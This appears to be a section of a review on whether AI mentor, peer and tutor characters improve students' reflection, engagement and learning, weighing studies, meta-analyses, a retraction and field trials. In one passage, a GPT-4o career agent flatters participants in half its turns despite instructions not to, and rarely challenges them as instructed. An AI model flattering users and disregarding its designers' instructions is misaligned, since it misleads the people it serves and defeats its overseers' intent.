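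### Trusting a mentor and teammates

Students' opinions of the two roles are easier to collect than evidence of learning. Joo and Ko (2025), in *[AI peers] are people learning from the same standpoint*, asked 56 South Korean high-school students about an AI mentor, Ms. Rosie, and two AI teammates, Anika and Jimmy. As part of a test of scientific English, the students worked with these characters to plan an investigation of a device that harvests energy from static electricity, and wrote a lab report.

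The characters had realistic faces and voices made with a video generator, but people wrote all their lines in advance. Students' answers to multiple-choice questions determined which feedback video they saw. The study therefore provides little evidence about characters that can hold a conversation.

On a scale from 1 to 4, students gave the characters an average of 3.54 for effectiveness (how much they seemed to help), 3.51 for trust, and 3.30 for social presence (the sense of being with somebody real). In Joo and Ko's statistical model, students who were one standard deviation higher in trust tended to be 0.65 standard deviations higher in social presence. On the same measure, social presence predicted perceived effectiveness with a coefficient of 0.88, and perceived effectiveness predicted willingness to use AI characters again with a coefficient of 0.78.

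Joo and Ko conclude that trust has to come first, but their data can't establish the order. The same students gave all the ratings in the same hour, and a student who liked the activity may have rated everything highly. Joo and Ko also changed their model after examining the data. In the original, trust and social presence contributed to effectiveness in parallel, not in a chain starting with trust, and the researchers had no second group of students to test the chain on.

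In written comments, one student reported feeling closer to the teammates than to the mentor because they were "people learning from the same standpoint", even though they were virtual. Another found it helpful when the teammates asked Ms. Rosie about difficulties the student was having. This suggests that a co-learner can help without making mistakes, by asking questions a student is too shy to ask. A third student found it hard to feel attached to characters who couldn't reply. Joo and Ko did not compare ratings of the mentor and the teammates in detail.

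They left learning outcomes for a later study, so the high effectiveness score reflects only opinions about learning. Such opinions can differ greatly from test results. In Kumar and colleagues' study, 70 percent of participants with only Alice and Charlie said they had learned something, yet fewer than half the group's test answers were right. Trust can also both help and hinder a critical-thinking lesson. The Korean students were right to trust their characters, which were accurate, but a co-learner that makes mistakes is useful only if students trust it enough to listen and still doubt it enough to check what it says.

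### What meta-analyses say about role

Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) combined 27 studies in *Do Generative AI-Powered Pedagogical Agents Improve Learners’ Academic Performance Effectively?* and found an average effect of 0.401 on academic performance. The character's instructional role made no significant difference, but effects were larger when a teacher directed the lesson.

Role may still affect learning despite the lack of a difference between roles, because a meta-analysis usually compares roles across different experiments. One experiment might use a peer in a two-week language course for adults, and another might use a tutor in a semester of school physics, with different tests and comparison groups. Any of these differences could hide an effect of role or be mistaken for one. Random assignment within one experiment, as in Kumar and colleagues' study, avoids this problem even when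 the sample is small.

The quality of the pooled studies is another reason for caution. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit in which Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, examined 14 of 39 meta-analyses of AI in education and found serious flaws. Some of the underlying studies did not measure learning. In one that did, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions. Such a comparison would make any AI character look effective, whether it acted as a tutor or a fellow student.

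## Do students reflect more, or only say that they do?

Students' reports of reflection should be treated as cautiously as their reports of learning. Students often say that a chatbot made them reflect, and raters find deeper reflection in what students write while a tool is prompting them. But in a controlled experiment with 93 students, fixed questions on a screen worked as well as a chatbot, and most of the gain had disappeared within a week. There is still no good evidence that a chatbot leaves students more reflective once it stops prompting them. Most of the research is also about reflection on work, teaching or careers rather than arguments.

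### What counts as evidence of reflection

The easiest way to measure reflection is to ask students about it. Only they have direct access to their thoughts, but they can usually guess which answer the researchers hope for, and they may mistake effort or irritation for depth. In Degen's German study, trainee teachers with a Socratic tutor reported more reflection but did not write better research questions.

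Trained raters can provide better evidence by grading what students write or say. *A four-category scheme for coding and assessing the level of reflection* (Kember, McKay and colleagues, 2008) offers one way to do this. York University's *Four Levels of Reflection* (2015) illustrates the scheme with a student's report on jogging. At the lowest level, the student follows the lab manual and then forgets about it. At the highest, the student realises they had always thought of exercise as a way to look better, and starts to value it for their health. The table applies the same levels to invented comments on the breakfast study.

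| Level | What a student might write |
|---|---|
| Habitual action | "I read the study, answered the questions and wrote a summary." |
| Understanding | "The study can't show that breakfast raises grades, because it doesn't rule out sleep." |
| Reflection | "I felt sharper when I started eating breakfast, but I also began going to bed earlier that month, so I can't tell which one helped." |
| Critical reflection | "I assumed that a study of 500 people must be right, and I've used that argument in my own essays. I now think it only deals with luck." |

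The first two comments don't count as reflection, although the second is correct and would earn good marks in a test. A student who examines an assumption and gives good reasons for keeping it also reaches the top level, critical reflection, which doesn't require a change of mind.

Raters don't always agree on what counts as reflection. In *A critical evaluation of the usefulness of a coding scheme* (2011), Bell, Kelton and colleagues applied an earlier scheme by Kember to journals from business courses, and their coders initially agreed on only 50 to 79 percent of the material. On average, 65 percent of the content was not reflection. Standards also vary between studies. *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* (2026) counts statements about goals and actions as reflection, including "I coded my robot to move and say word problems." Under Kember's scheme, that would probably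 count only as description, so two studies that both report more reflection may have found different things.

The most convincing evidence is what students do later, when nobody asks them to reflect. Suppose a student reads a headline about vitamins and writes, unprompted, that they have been misled by a large sample before. They can't have written this just to answer a tutor's question. Such evidence is hard to collect and misses students who reflect silently, but it comes closest to showing that reflection has become a habit.

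### Pensée: a chatbot compared with a worksheet

In *Moving Beyond Review*, Neshaei, Davis and Käser (2026) tested a writing tool, Pensée, with 93 students training as medical assistants in Switzerland. The students wrote about events at work, so the experiment measured reflection but not the ability to judge arguments. Pensée's chatbot asked questions but did not play a fellow student or any other distinctive character.

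The tool divides writing into planning, translation (turning ideas into text) and review. During planning, a chatbot built on GPT-4o asks why the event went well or badly, which skills it required, whether the student has been in a similar situation before, and what they would change. A second model checks whether the student has answered all the questions at each stage before the chatbot moves on. The program also picks out key concepts from the answers and displays them, with quotations, beside the page where the student writes. During review, it marks which of six parts the text contains: description, feelings, evaluation, analysis, conclusion and action plan.

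The researchers randomly assigned 45 students to this version and 48 to one with no AI in the planning and translation phases. The control students answered the same questions in fixed text boxes and could see their full answers as they wrote. Both groups received AI feedback during review, so the comparison tests the conversation and the key concepts rather than AI support as a whole.

Each student wrote one text before using the tool, another with it a week later, and a third without it up to seven days after that. For depth, the raters awarded up to four points for metacognition, which here meant explaining what went well, what went less well, which skills mattered and what to do differently. They gave up to two points for connections to other situations and up to three for organization. They then converted each score to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the three. With the tool, the chatbot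 group's average depth was

(0.58 + 0.12 + 0.64) / 3 ≈ 0.45

| Average score | Before | With the tool | Without it, up to a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, chatbot | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Depth, fixed questions | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Metacognition, chatbot | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Metacognition, fixed questions | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

Both groups wrote much deeper reflections with the tool, and the chatbot made no significant difference. The number of parts in their texts followed the same pattern, rising from about two to more than four and then falling back to 2.4 in both groups. The only significant gain that lasted was in metacognition among students with the fixed questions. The two groups' changes over time did not differ significantly, so this gain doesn't show that fixed questions work better than a chatbot. The paper's abstract attributes the deeper reflection to support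 during planning and translation, which is accurate only if "support" includes the fixed questions.

Even the gain with the tool may be partly an artefact of the study's design. Neshaei and colleagues based the questions and the grading of depth on the same model of reflection, so students could earn points by copying their answers into their texts. The topic also changed, since students used the tool to write about something they had handled very well, while their first and last texts were about something that had not gone as planned.

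The conversation may have added so little because it was much like filling in a worksheet. In the chat logs, the chatbot ended nearly every message with a question, while only three students asked it one, each time to clarify a term. Students wrote about 18 words per answer to the chatbot and 19 in the text boxes, and in both groups their answers became much shorter as they went on. The chatbot might have achieved more by objecting to weak explanations, which a worksheet can't do.

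Other comparisons with fixed questions have also found no clear advantage for AI. *A GAI-Based Chatbot for Scaffolding Self-Regulated Learning* (Hilliger, Pérez-Sanagustín and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Kumar and others in which students reflected with either a language model or a questionnaire. Both groups did better in later assessments than students who passively reviewed the material, and their results did not differ significantly from each other.

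*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) compared people who spent four days discussing their careers with a GPT-4o agent with people who answered nearly identical questions in an online journal. In the larger of its two studies, which 224 people completed, those who used the agent ended up exploring their options in less depth than those who kept the journal. They were also less committed to their plans and more doubtful, but more flexible. All these differences were small and came from questionnaires. More doubt might be welcome in a critical-thinking lesson, but shallower exploration would not.

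Nepal and colleagues then examined all 17,930 messages and found that the agent had followed only some of its instructions. It kept its replies short, as instructed, but praised participants in half its turns despite being told not to flatter them. It almost never challenged them, although the designers had told it to do so gently. The journal prompted people for each decision once, while the agent asked again when they hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up the most doubtful. They may have been harder to satisfy because they already had doubts, so this doesn't prove that the pressure caused their doubts.

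The missing challenges matter most for critical thinking, because people rarely notice their own assumptions unless someone challenges them. A designer who read only the agent's instructions would think it was doing so. A teacher can expect good questions to deepen what students write during a lesson, but needs another reason to ask them through a chatbot.

### Does more talk mean deeper thought?

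A chatbot can get people to say more. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes*, Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025) asked 41 university instructors, teaching assistants and other staff to discuss a teaching problem with two chatbots for ten minutes each. Both played an expert on teaching, but the Socratic one asked short questions and the narrative one offered long lists of suggestions. Participants sent the Socratic chatbot a median of 10 messages, totalling 160 words, and the narrative one 4 messages, totalling 106 words.

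Much of this difference comes from the format. The narrative chatbot produced a median of 1,765 words, compared with 431 for the Socratic one. At about 240 words a minute, reading 1,765 words would take more than seven of the ten minutes, leaving little time to type. Messages to the Socratic chatbot were also shorter, averaging about 18 words compared with 25 for the narrative one. People tend to answer questions and read lists, whether or not either makes them think.

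Chen and colleagues never graded the messages for depth, so their study can't show which chatbot led to deeper thought. Participants rated the two chatbots about equally for prompting reflection, and 21 preferred the narrative version while 13 preferred the Socratic one. However, 18 credited the Socratic chatbot with what they had learned, compared with 13 for the narrative one. One participant said the Socratic chatbot's questions "made me reflect on my teaching". The two versions also ran on different language models, a specially trained Llama 2 and ChatGPT, so the researchers can't attribute the results to conversation style alone.

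Favero and colleagues note that a long conversation may involve little reasoning if the student mainly accepts suggestions. Their finding that MAIKE students devoted more of their messages to the argument itself is therefore more informative than a count of messages, though it still doesn't show how deeply the students thought.

Researchers can also grade the questions that students ask. Brazão and Tinoca (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and critical thinking*, studied 25 first-year education students who used chatbots in small groups during a semester-long course on research methods. The researchers sorted the questions into five levels:

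- **General** questions ask what something is, such as "What is qualitative research?"
- **Specific** questions ask for details, for example about designing a questionnaire.
- **Applied** questions connect an idea to practice.
- **Integrative** questions link ideas or fields, for example by comparing qualitative and quantitative research.
- **Critical engagement** questions challenge assumptions or ask about limitations.

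Of the 37 questions counted, 11 were at the critical level and only 2 were integrative. The abstract describes questioning centred on these two levels, but almost two-thirds of the questions were at the lower three. The counts are also hard to reconcile with the examples. The paper prints general, specific and applied questions from one group, but its table of totals shows none at those levels for that group.

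Brazão and Tinoca acknowledge that they had no comparison group and did not test critical thinking before or after the course, so they can't say that the chatbots improved it. Students wrote up their logs after class and may have left out exchanges that seemed trivial or unflattering. The groups also got some of their questions from the course. One group's first "question" repeats a syllabus heading word for word, so it is weak evidence of the students' own thinking.

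Even an accurate count of critical questions would be a doubtful measure of reflection. A student who asks a chatbot for the criticisms of qualitative research is asking a critical question but letting the chatbot do the criticizing. The student would show more reflection by writing, "I trusted these interviews because they agreed with me. How could I check them?"

Reflective writing can also reveal a lack of critical thinking. Hadjileontiadou, Kapsidis and Tsetsiou (2026), in *ChatGPT as Pedagogical Agent in Higher Education*, built ChatGPT into learning activities for two groups of trainee teachers, of 20 and 12, and analysed the trainees' written reflections. They concluded that the trainees lacked the skills to distinguish ChatGPT's creativity from a human's and to evaluate its output critically. The groups were small, and the researchers don't claim that their findings generalise, but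 the results suggest that trainees can write reflections about working with an AI without properly questioning its output.

### When students can skip the reflection

Many experiments require people to use a chatbot. In an ordinary course, students can ignore it or use it for something else. Hilliger and colleagues spent three years developing a chatbot to help university students plan, carry out and reflect on their learning. The project involved 276 students in 10 courses, but these figures cover three different tools:

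- In 2022, students received planning advice by email and text message, with no chatbot at all.
- In 2023, a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram answered questions about the course. Students liked the novelty at first, but used it less as time went on.
- In 2024, a web-based chatbot acted as a Socratic tutor, using activities designed by the instructor and the assigned readings.

Only the last version was a Socratic tutor, and the researchers tried it in a single class of 34. Fifteen students used it, eight of them throughout the term. The other seven sent an average of 1.3 messages each. The researchers interviewed five of the eight regular users, who valued the tutor's knowledge of the readings. However, students mostly used it to get answers rather than to be questioned. The interviews are useful for improving the design but provide little information about the students who stayed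 away, and Hilliger and colleagues do not claim that the chatbot improved self-regulation. The randomised trial of Study Mode found no significant advantage in self-regulation.

Students can also like the rest of a tool but skip the reflection. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) had 25 trainee therapists practise spoken conversations with AI characters who played patients. After each session, the program randomly chose one of four review activities. Trainees reflected either on the whole session or on particular things they had said, with or without AI feedback. The trial concerned counselling skills. Because every trainee practised with the characters, it compares ways of reviewing a conversation and doesn't test the effect of the characters.

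Trainees completed reflections on particular replies after 16 of 88 sessions, and reflections on the whole session after only 1 of 48. A software fault hid some of the prompts for whole-session reflection, which may explain part of the gap, but trainees usually skipped the reflections on particular replies too.

The activity that trainees rated most useful showed them one of their own replies beside an AI alternative and asked them to write a better version. Of the 17 recorded responses, 10 combined the two versions, 5 copied the AI's wording and 2 kept the original. This suggests that most of the trainees who responded did some thinking of their own. But the researchers measured reflection by text length, so wordier answers scored higher.

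An exercise that feels useful doesn't necessarily improve what people do next. After this popular activity, trainees asked fewer strong questions in their next practice session. Louie and colleagues suggest that the trainees may have been trying other techniques, and since the trial tested four skills, one bad result could also be due to chance.

### Compliance or the start of a habit?

A student who answers "What did you assume?" may be reflecting, or may just be trying to finish the exercise. Sceptics can therefore argue that prompted answers show compliance rather than a habit of reflection. Results from Pensée support this argument, because students made connections when asked but hadn't learned to do so unprompted. With questions about similar situations, their score for making connections rose from almost nothing to 0.12 with the chatbot and 0.14 with the text boxes. A week later, without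 the questions, it was close to zero again.

The usual reply is that habits begin as prompted practice. A music student counts aloud because the teacher insists, and later keeps time without being told. The best evidence for a similar process in critical thinking comes from a physics course that didn't use AI. Holmes, Wieman and Bonn (*Teaching critical thinking*, 2015) taught about 130 first-year students to compare measurements with each other or with a theoretical model, decide what any disagreement meant, and then improve the experiment. According to the paper's supplement, they withdrew support gradually, removing first the written instructions, then the marks for following them, and finally the instructors' help.

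In week 2, when the instructions asked for improvements, nearly all the students proposed or made them. In weeks 16 and 17, with the instructions gone, more than half still did. Almost none of the roughly 130 students who had taken the course a year earlier did so at any point. Students from the new course were also nearly four times as likely to notice that a standard model didn't fit their data.

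Some of them may still have been doing what they thought their instructors wanted. But about a third of the students went on to a second-year course with different instructors and experiments, where a similar share continued to improve their methods. In that course, 40 percent correctly explained why a model failed, compared with 10 percent of those who had taken the older version of the first-year course. These results are much harder to dismiss as compliance, although the comparison group came from an earlier year and the researchers did not assign students at random.

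Bishop (2026), in *Crafting a Critical Thinking Course that Sticks with Students*, likewise reports two large studies suggesting that a critical-thinking class can lastingly improve how students think about everyday issues. Both Bishop's course and the physics labs suggest that teaching can change students' thinking long after a lesson ends, but neither tested an AI character, and improving an experiment isn't quite the same as examining one's own beliefs.

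The physics students practised for months, received marks and feedback, and lost their support step by step. Pensée's students used the tool in one session of about 50 minutes, then lost its support all at once. The Pensée results are a fair test of a single session, but they don't show what would happen if a chatbot asked such questions for a whole term and gradually stopped.

Prompting for longer could also backfire if the chatbot never reduces its prompts. Hilliger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Han and others in which a chatbot helped students who were poor at regulating their own learning, but those who were already good at it became less engaged and performed worse. One way to avoid this is to prompt only students who need it. The dialogue agent in *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* gave no extra prompts to one learner who was already giving reflective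 answers. If such an agent's logs showed that students needed fewer prompts over a term, that would be some evidence that they were forming a habit, provided that the agent could distinguish real reflection from sentences that only sound reflective.

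## Do students who are more engaged also learn more?

More engaged students often learn more, but getting students more engaged doesn't reliably improve their learning. They can enjoy a character, spend longer with it and write more without thinking harder. Meta-analyses suggest that characters improve learning by a small to moderate amount, but none of their main results concerns critical thinking, and a journal has retracted the best-known estimate for ChatGPT. Of three field trials of AI tutors in 2026, one found a clear gain, one a small gain and one a loss. All three tested general tutoring software without distinctive characters, and none measured critical thinking.

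### Why engagement and learning can part

A student may like Maya because she is funny, and enjoy the lesson without ever checking what she says. Time is just as ambiguous, since a student may spend twenty minutes with a tutor working out why sleep matters or waiting for an animation to finish. Students can also reply often while contributing little, for instance by typing "yes", "sleep" and "not sure" while the tutor does the reasoning. In Tanprasert and colleagues' study, students took more turns with the argumentative Riley, but their arguments were no stronger.

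In *The ICAP Framework* (2014), Michelene Chi and Ruth Wylie proposed sorting such cases by what students do with the material. The letters stand for interactive, constructive, active and passive engagement. The table lists them from least to most demanding.

| Engagement | What a student might do with the breakfast study |
|---|---|
| Passive | Listen while a tutor explains why the study needs a control group |
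| Active | Highlight the number of pupils, or copy out the definition of a control group |
| Constructive | Explain in their own words how sleep could produce the same result |
| Interactive | Argue with Maya, with each of them adding to or challenging what the other has said |

Chi and Wylie predict that students learn more with each step up the scale. A student who only listens may store the explanation as an isolated fact. Copying or highlighting it helps connect it to what the student already knows, and explaining it means working out something the lesson didn't supply. In an interactive exchange, where both partners contribute ideas and respond to each other's, they can also reach ideas neither would have had alone. Even a long conversation isn't interactive in this sense if the character does all the explaining and the student types "OK".

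The scale relies on what an observer can see, so it misclassifies a student who listens in silence while thinking of a rival explanation. It also doesn't measure whether the student's ideas are right. A student who explains to Leo at length why a sample of 500 rules out sleep as an explanation is rated constructive, even though they are practising a mistake.

Even with a perfect measure of engagement, it would be hard to tell cause from effect, because motivated students tend to both take part more and learn more. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a maths tutor that schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, offered to 6,000 middle-school pupils. Pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon avatar of their own teacher. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less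 or not at all. Motivated pupils may have used it more and done well anyway, so the study can't show that Goblins caused the difference.

Half the pupils solved that many problems, which is unusual for educational software. Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, who studied Goblins, suspects that the avatar attracted them. If so, that would support using characters, but nobody compared Goblins to the same tutor without an avatar. Only 6 percent of pupils used Goblins for at least half an hour a week.

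To find out whether engagement causes learning, researchers have to raise it for some students and not for others. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two randomised trials that did this with an AI literacy program in elementary schools. Some children worked alone, while others had an adult whose job was to keep them engaged rather than to teach. Nearly half of the children who worked alone never used the program, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. The adults raised engagement by 71 to 80 percent, but this added only one to four minutes a week, and achievement did not improve. Because the children used the program so little, the trials are a weak test of whether engagement improves learning.

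University studies have found a similar gap. In *Interact More, Learn More?*, a randomised trial in an introductory marketing course, an AI tutor made no significant difference to students' interest, confidence or performance, and students who used it more often did no better. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, an instructor who writes online as rojasc describes a semester-long experiment in which students with AI felt more engaged and confident but got about the same grades. They attended more classes and spent less time studying outside them. The instructor counts this as a gain in efficiency, but it would be less welcome in a critical-thinking course if students would have spent the saved time reasoning.

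### What the meta-analyses of characters compared

Meta-analyses combine many such studies, but they differ in what they test. Castro-Alonso, Wong and colleagues examined whether adding an on-screen character helps students learn (*Effectiveness of multimedia pedagogical agents predicted by diverse theories*, 2021). Dai, Ke and colleagues examined whether AI makes such characters more effective (*Effects of Artificial Intelligence-Powered Virtual Agents on Learning Outcomes in Computer-Based Simulations*, 2024). Cheng and colleagues looked at characters built on generative AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence-Powered Educational Agents Affect Students’ Learning?*, presented in Los Angeles in April 2026, covered AI-powered agents more broadly.

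| What the meta-analysis examined | Evidence | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| On-screen characters against no character | 32 effect sizes | 0.20 |
| AI-powered against other virtual characters, in simulations | 49 effect sizes from 22 studies | 0.43 |
| Generative-AI characters | 27 studies | 0.40 |
| AI-powered educational agents | 41 effect sizes from 37 studies | 0.26 |

The best estimate is that adding a character to a lesson raises scores by 0.20 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with a character would do better than about 58 percent of students without one. Lifelike characters seem to have no advantage. Castro-Alonso and colleagues found that two-dimensional characters tended to help more (0.38) than three-dimensional ones (0.11), while voice, movement and gestures made no clear difference.

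Dai and colleagues compared AI characters with characters that had no AI, so the 0.43 doesn't mean that AI characters help twice as much. Much of this AI was also older than today's chatbots. The pooled studies include one of a tutor that reacted to where students were looking and a trial of treatment for children with social anxiety.

The two most recent estimates disagree about whether longer use helps. Cheng and colleagues found that duration made no difference. The Los Angeles meta-analysis found an effect of 0.07 for studies shorter than a week and 1.01 for those that lasted 10 to 15 weeks. Students may well need time to benefit from a character, but an effect of 1.01 is hard to believe. It is about three times the average for tutoring programs, which Oreopoulos and Low (2026) put at about 0.3 in *One Click Away*. A few unusual studies or weak comparison groups are a more likely explanation.

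For schools, the broadest evidence comes from *Virtual Characters Help K–12 Students Learn and Improve Motivation* (2025), which draws on what its authors call the most comprehensive dataset to date. They conclude that characters improve both learning and motivation, whereas earlier, smaller reviews had reached mixed conclusions about schoolchildren. Improvements in both don't show that pupils learned more because they were more motivated, since a character could make one part of a lesson clearer and another part more fun.

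None of the five meta-analyses lists critical thinking among its main results. They measured learning in general, academic performance or motivation. A teacher can reasonably infer that a character tends to help a little with whatever a course already tests, but not that it helps students judge evidence better.

### The retracted estimate for ChatGPT

One well-known meta-analysis, since retracted, reported a result closer to critical thinking, though it studied ChatGPT rather than characters. In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University combined 51 studies and reported a large effect on learning performance (0.867) and a moderate one (about 0.46) on higher-order thinking, a broad category that includes critical thinking. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) counts more than 500 citations of the meta-analysis by other researchers.

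*Humanities & Social Sciences Communications* retracted Wang and Fan's meta-analysis on 22 April 2026 (*Retraction Note*, 2026). According to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026), the editor cited "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined confidence in its conclusions, and Wang and Fan did not reply to the journal.

The note gave no further details, but critics had already described the problems. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* lists many errors in the data taken from the original studies, inconsistent reporting and faulty analysis. The critics called on the journal to act after two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan had settled nothing. Errors in copying data can change a result completely. For example, mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation in a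 study with 25 students per group would make the effect look five times as large.

Other critics objected to the studies Wang and Fan included. 404 Media quotes Ilkka Tuomi, who found that some came from low-quality and potentially predatory journals. Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh doubted that researchers could have run and published dozens of good trials within two and a half years of ChatGPT's launch.

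Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, checked the studies one by one. The 51 included a duplicate, a paper that had itself been retracted, another meta-analysis, and a study that didn't compare an experimental group with a control group. In two more, students never used ChatGPT themselves. This left 46 comparisons, in which Lawson and colleagues looked for differences between the groups other than ChatGPT:

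- In 4 comparisons, both groups clearly got the same kinds of teaching.
- In 17, the teaching differed, nearly always in favour of the ChatGPT group.
- In 25, the papers didn't describe the teaching well enough to tell.

Such differences offer another explanation for the result, since feedback on an essay, for example, can help whether or not it comes from ChatGPT.

Lawson and colleagues judged that 28 of the 46 comparisons tested learning directly and without ChatGPT's help. The ChatGPT group did significantly better in 18 of those 28, but only 2 of the 18 clearly gave both groups similar teaching, equal practice for the test and equal time.

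A poorly described study can still be sound. When Lawson and colleagues gave unclear cases the benefit of the doubt, 29 of the 46 comparisons passed all three checks. The retraction therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT fails to help students learn or think, but nobody should cite the figure for higher-order thinking as evidence that it helps. Deng and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis of ChatGPT is not independent confirmation, because it includes 31 of Wang and Fan's 51 studies.

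### Three field trials of AI tutors

Large field trials are a better guide to what happens when schools and universities adopt an AI tutor. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports Google DeepMind's trial of a tutor built on its Gemini model. Eight weeks of teacher-led use raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. Stronger students gained the most, so such a tutor could widen the gap between them and weaker students. Since Google was testing its own tutor, there is good reason to want an independent trial.

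Oreopoulos and Low ran a longer trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. They tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions and withholds answers, within the online practice program Khan Academy. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use the program during existing maths sessions for pupils who were behind. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, often with practice software but without an AI tutor.

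Over a school year, the program raised maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers to emphasise a gain of 0.14, the estimate for pupils who took part for a full year. Both figures come from the same comparison. Pupils left the remedial sessions once they had caught up, but Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis, since dropping the most successful pupils would have biased it. In the second year, pupils in the chosen grades were in the sessions for only about 60 percent of the time, so the estimated effect on someone who stayed throughout is roughly

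0.084 / 0.6 = 0.14

This is reasonable if the program helped pupils only while they were in the sessions. If they kept benefiting after they left, 0.14 is too high. Either way, the figure combines the effects of the practice and the tutor. The tutor may have added little, since pupils learned about as much per hour as other researchers had estimated for Khan Academy without AI.

Although 96 percent of pupils wrote to the tutor, Khanmigo, at least once, the typical pupil did so in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low sorted the second-year messages by type.

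| What pupils sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A short answer to Khanmigo's question, without an explanation | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A low-effort reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

On Chi and Wylie's scale, only about one message in seven was clearly constructive. The short answers are harder to classify, because a pupil who types "6 x 8" may have thought hard, and a tutor that asks one small question at a time invites short answers. Replies to Socratic tutors for critical thinking could be hard to classify for the same reasons, since a student who answers "sleep" may have worked out a rival explanation or just guessed.

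Among pupils with access to the tutor, those who mastered more skills each week improved more on the maths test. Once the researchers took mastered skills into account, the number of chats did not predict further improvement. This is a reason not to treat the number of chats as a sign of learning, though it doesn't prove that chatting was useless, because pupils chose how much to chat.

In January 2026 Khan Academy made its tutor easier to find by having the chat window open automatically, but this did not detectably change how often pupils wrote to it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that a keen student could already use it as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way."

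Students at the University of Maryland did worse in courses with an AI tutor. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, a trial with 2,379 undergraduates, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add a study assistant built on GPT-4o to their course pages in fall 2025. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant when the researchers compared sections of the same course. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but this difference was not significant by the usual standard.

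Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments (a drop of 0.90 standard deviations) and visited the course site on fewer days. About 74 percent of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7 percent were for feedback on the student's own work. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have displaced activities that help students learn.

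### Could a tool that few students used lower everyone's grades?

Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, praised the use of random assignment but rejected many of the paper's main claims. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of students with access ever used the assistant. About 40 percent of those used it in just one session. If the assistant harmed only its users, an average loss of 0.37 across everyone would require each user to lose about

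0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5

standard deviations. A loss that large would take a student from the middle of the class to nearly the bottom, in many cases after a single session.

The assistant could have affected students who never opened it. Some instructors might have changed how they taught, or students might have taken its presence as permission to use ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues say readers should consider the wider use of AI at the university. These explanations are possible, but low use of the assistant does not make any of them more likely.

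Chance could also explain the result. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders or a few courses with little online work could shift the averages considerably. Comparing sections of the same course reduces this problem, but two instructors can still grade the same course differently.

The assistant also rarely acted as a tutor. By default it answered questions directly, and at the end of the semester only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't apply to more guided tutoring. The trial is therefore better evidence about giving students an optional question-answering tool than about tutoring them with AI, and teachers can't learn from it whether a character like Dr. Quinn would lower grades.

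### Teachers, choice and the test

Who controlled the software may partly explain the contrast between the trials. In Sierra Leone, teachers led its use. In Tennessee, teachers supervised the practice, but pupils decided whether to talk to the tutor, and at Maryland the assistant was entirely optional. Cheng and colleagues also found larger effects in teacher-directed lessons, and teachers chose the problems that pupils solved in Goblins. In a critical-thinking course, teachers may likewise have to build the character's challenges into the lesson instead of leaving students to ask for them.

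Teacher-led use can't be the whole explanation. In the literacy trials, adults kept children engaged without raising their achievement. The field trials also differed in software and setting. One was in Sierra Leone, and the two in the United States involved middle-school pupils and undergraduates. A teacher who leads a lesson with AI may also teach it better in other ways, so some of the gain in Sierra Leone may be due to the teachers rather than the AI tutor.

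What students have to do after a mistake may matter more than how much they talk. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 pupils in one Tennessee district to use maths practice software with or without AI help. Some pupils also had to show mastery by answering three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Pupils with AI help progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions, so counting questions would make them look less engaged. On a test a week later, the most promising results came from combining AI help with the mastery rule, but even these gains were only marginally significant and were mainly on material pupils had practised.

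The trials also measured learning differently. The Tennessee pupils took a standardised maths test, which is more reliable than a grade from their own teacher. But Khan Academy chose their exercises using their earlier scores on the same test, so the exercises may have suited that test unusually well. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from the state exam, which was not used to choose exercises.

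Maryland's final grades are harder to interpret. If a course gives marks for online discussions or quizzes, students who skip them will get lower grades even if they understand the material just as well. Lower engagement would then go with lower grades partly because the grade counts engagement. Similarly, in a critical-thinking course that gives marks for talking with a character, students who sent more messages could get better grades without becoming any better at judging claims.

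## When do students let the AI do the thinking?

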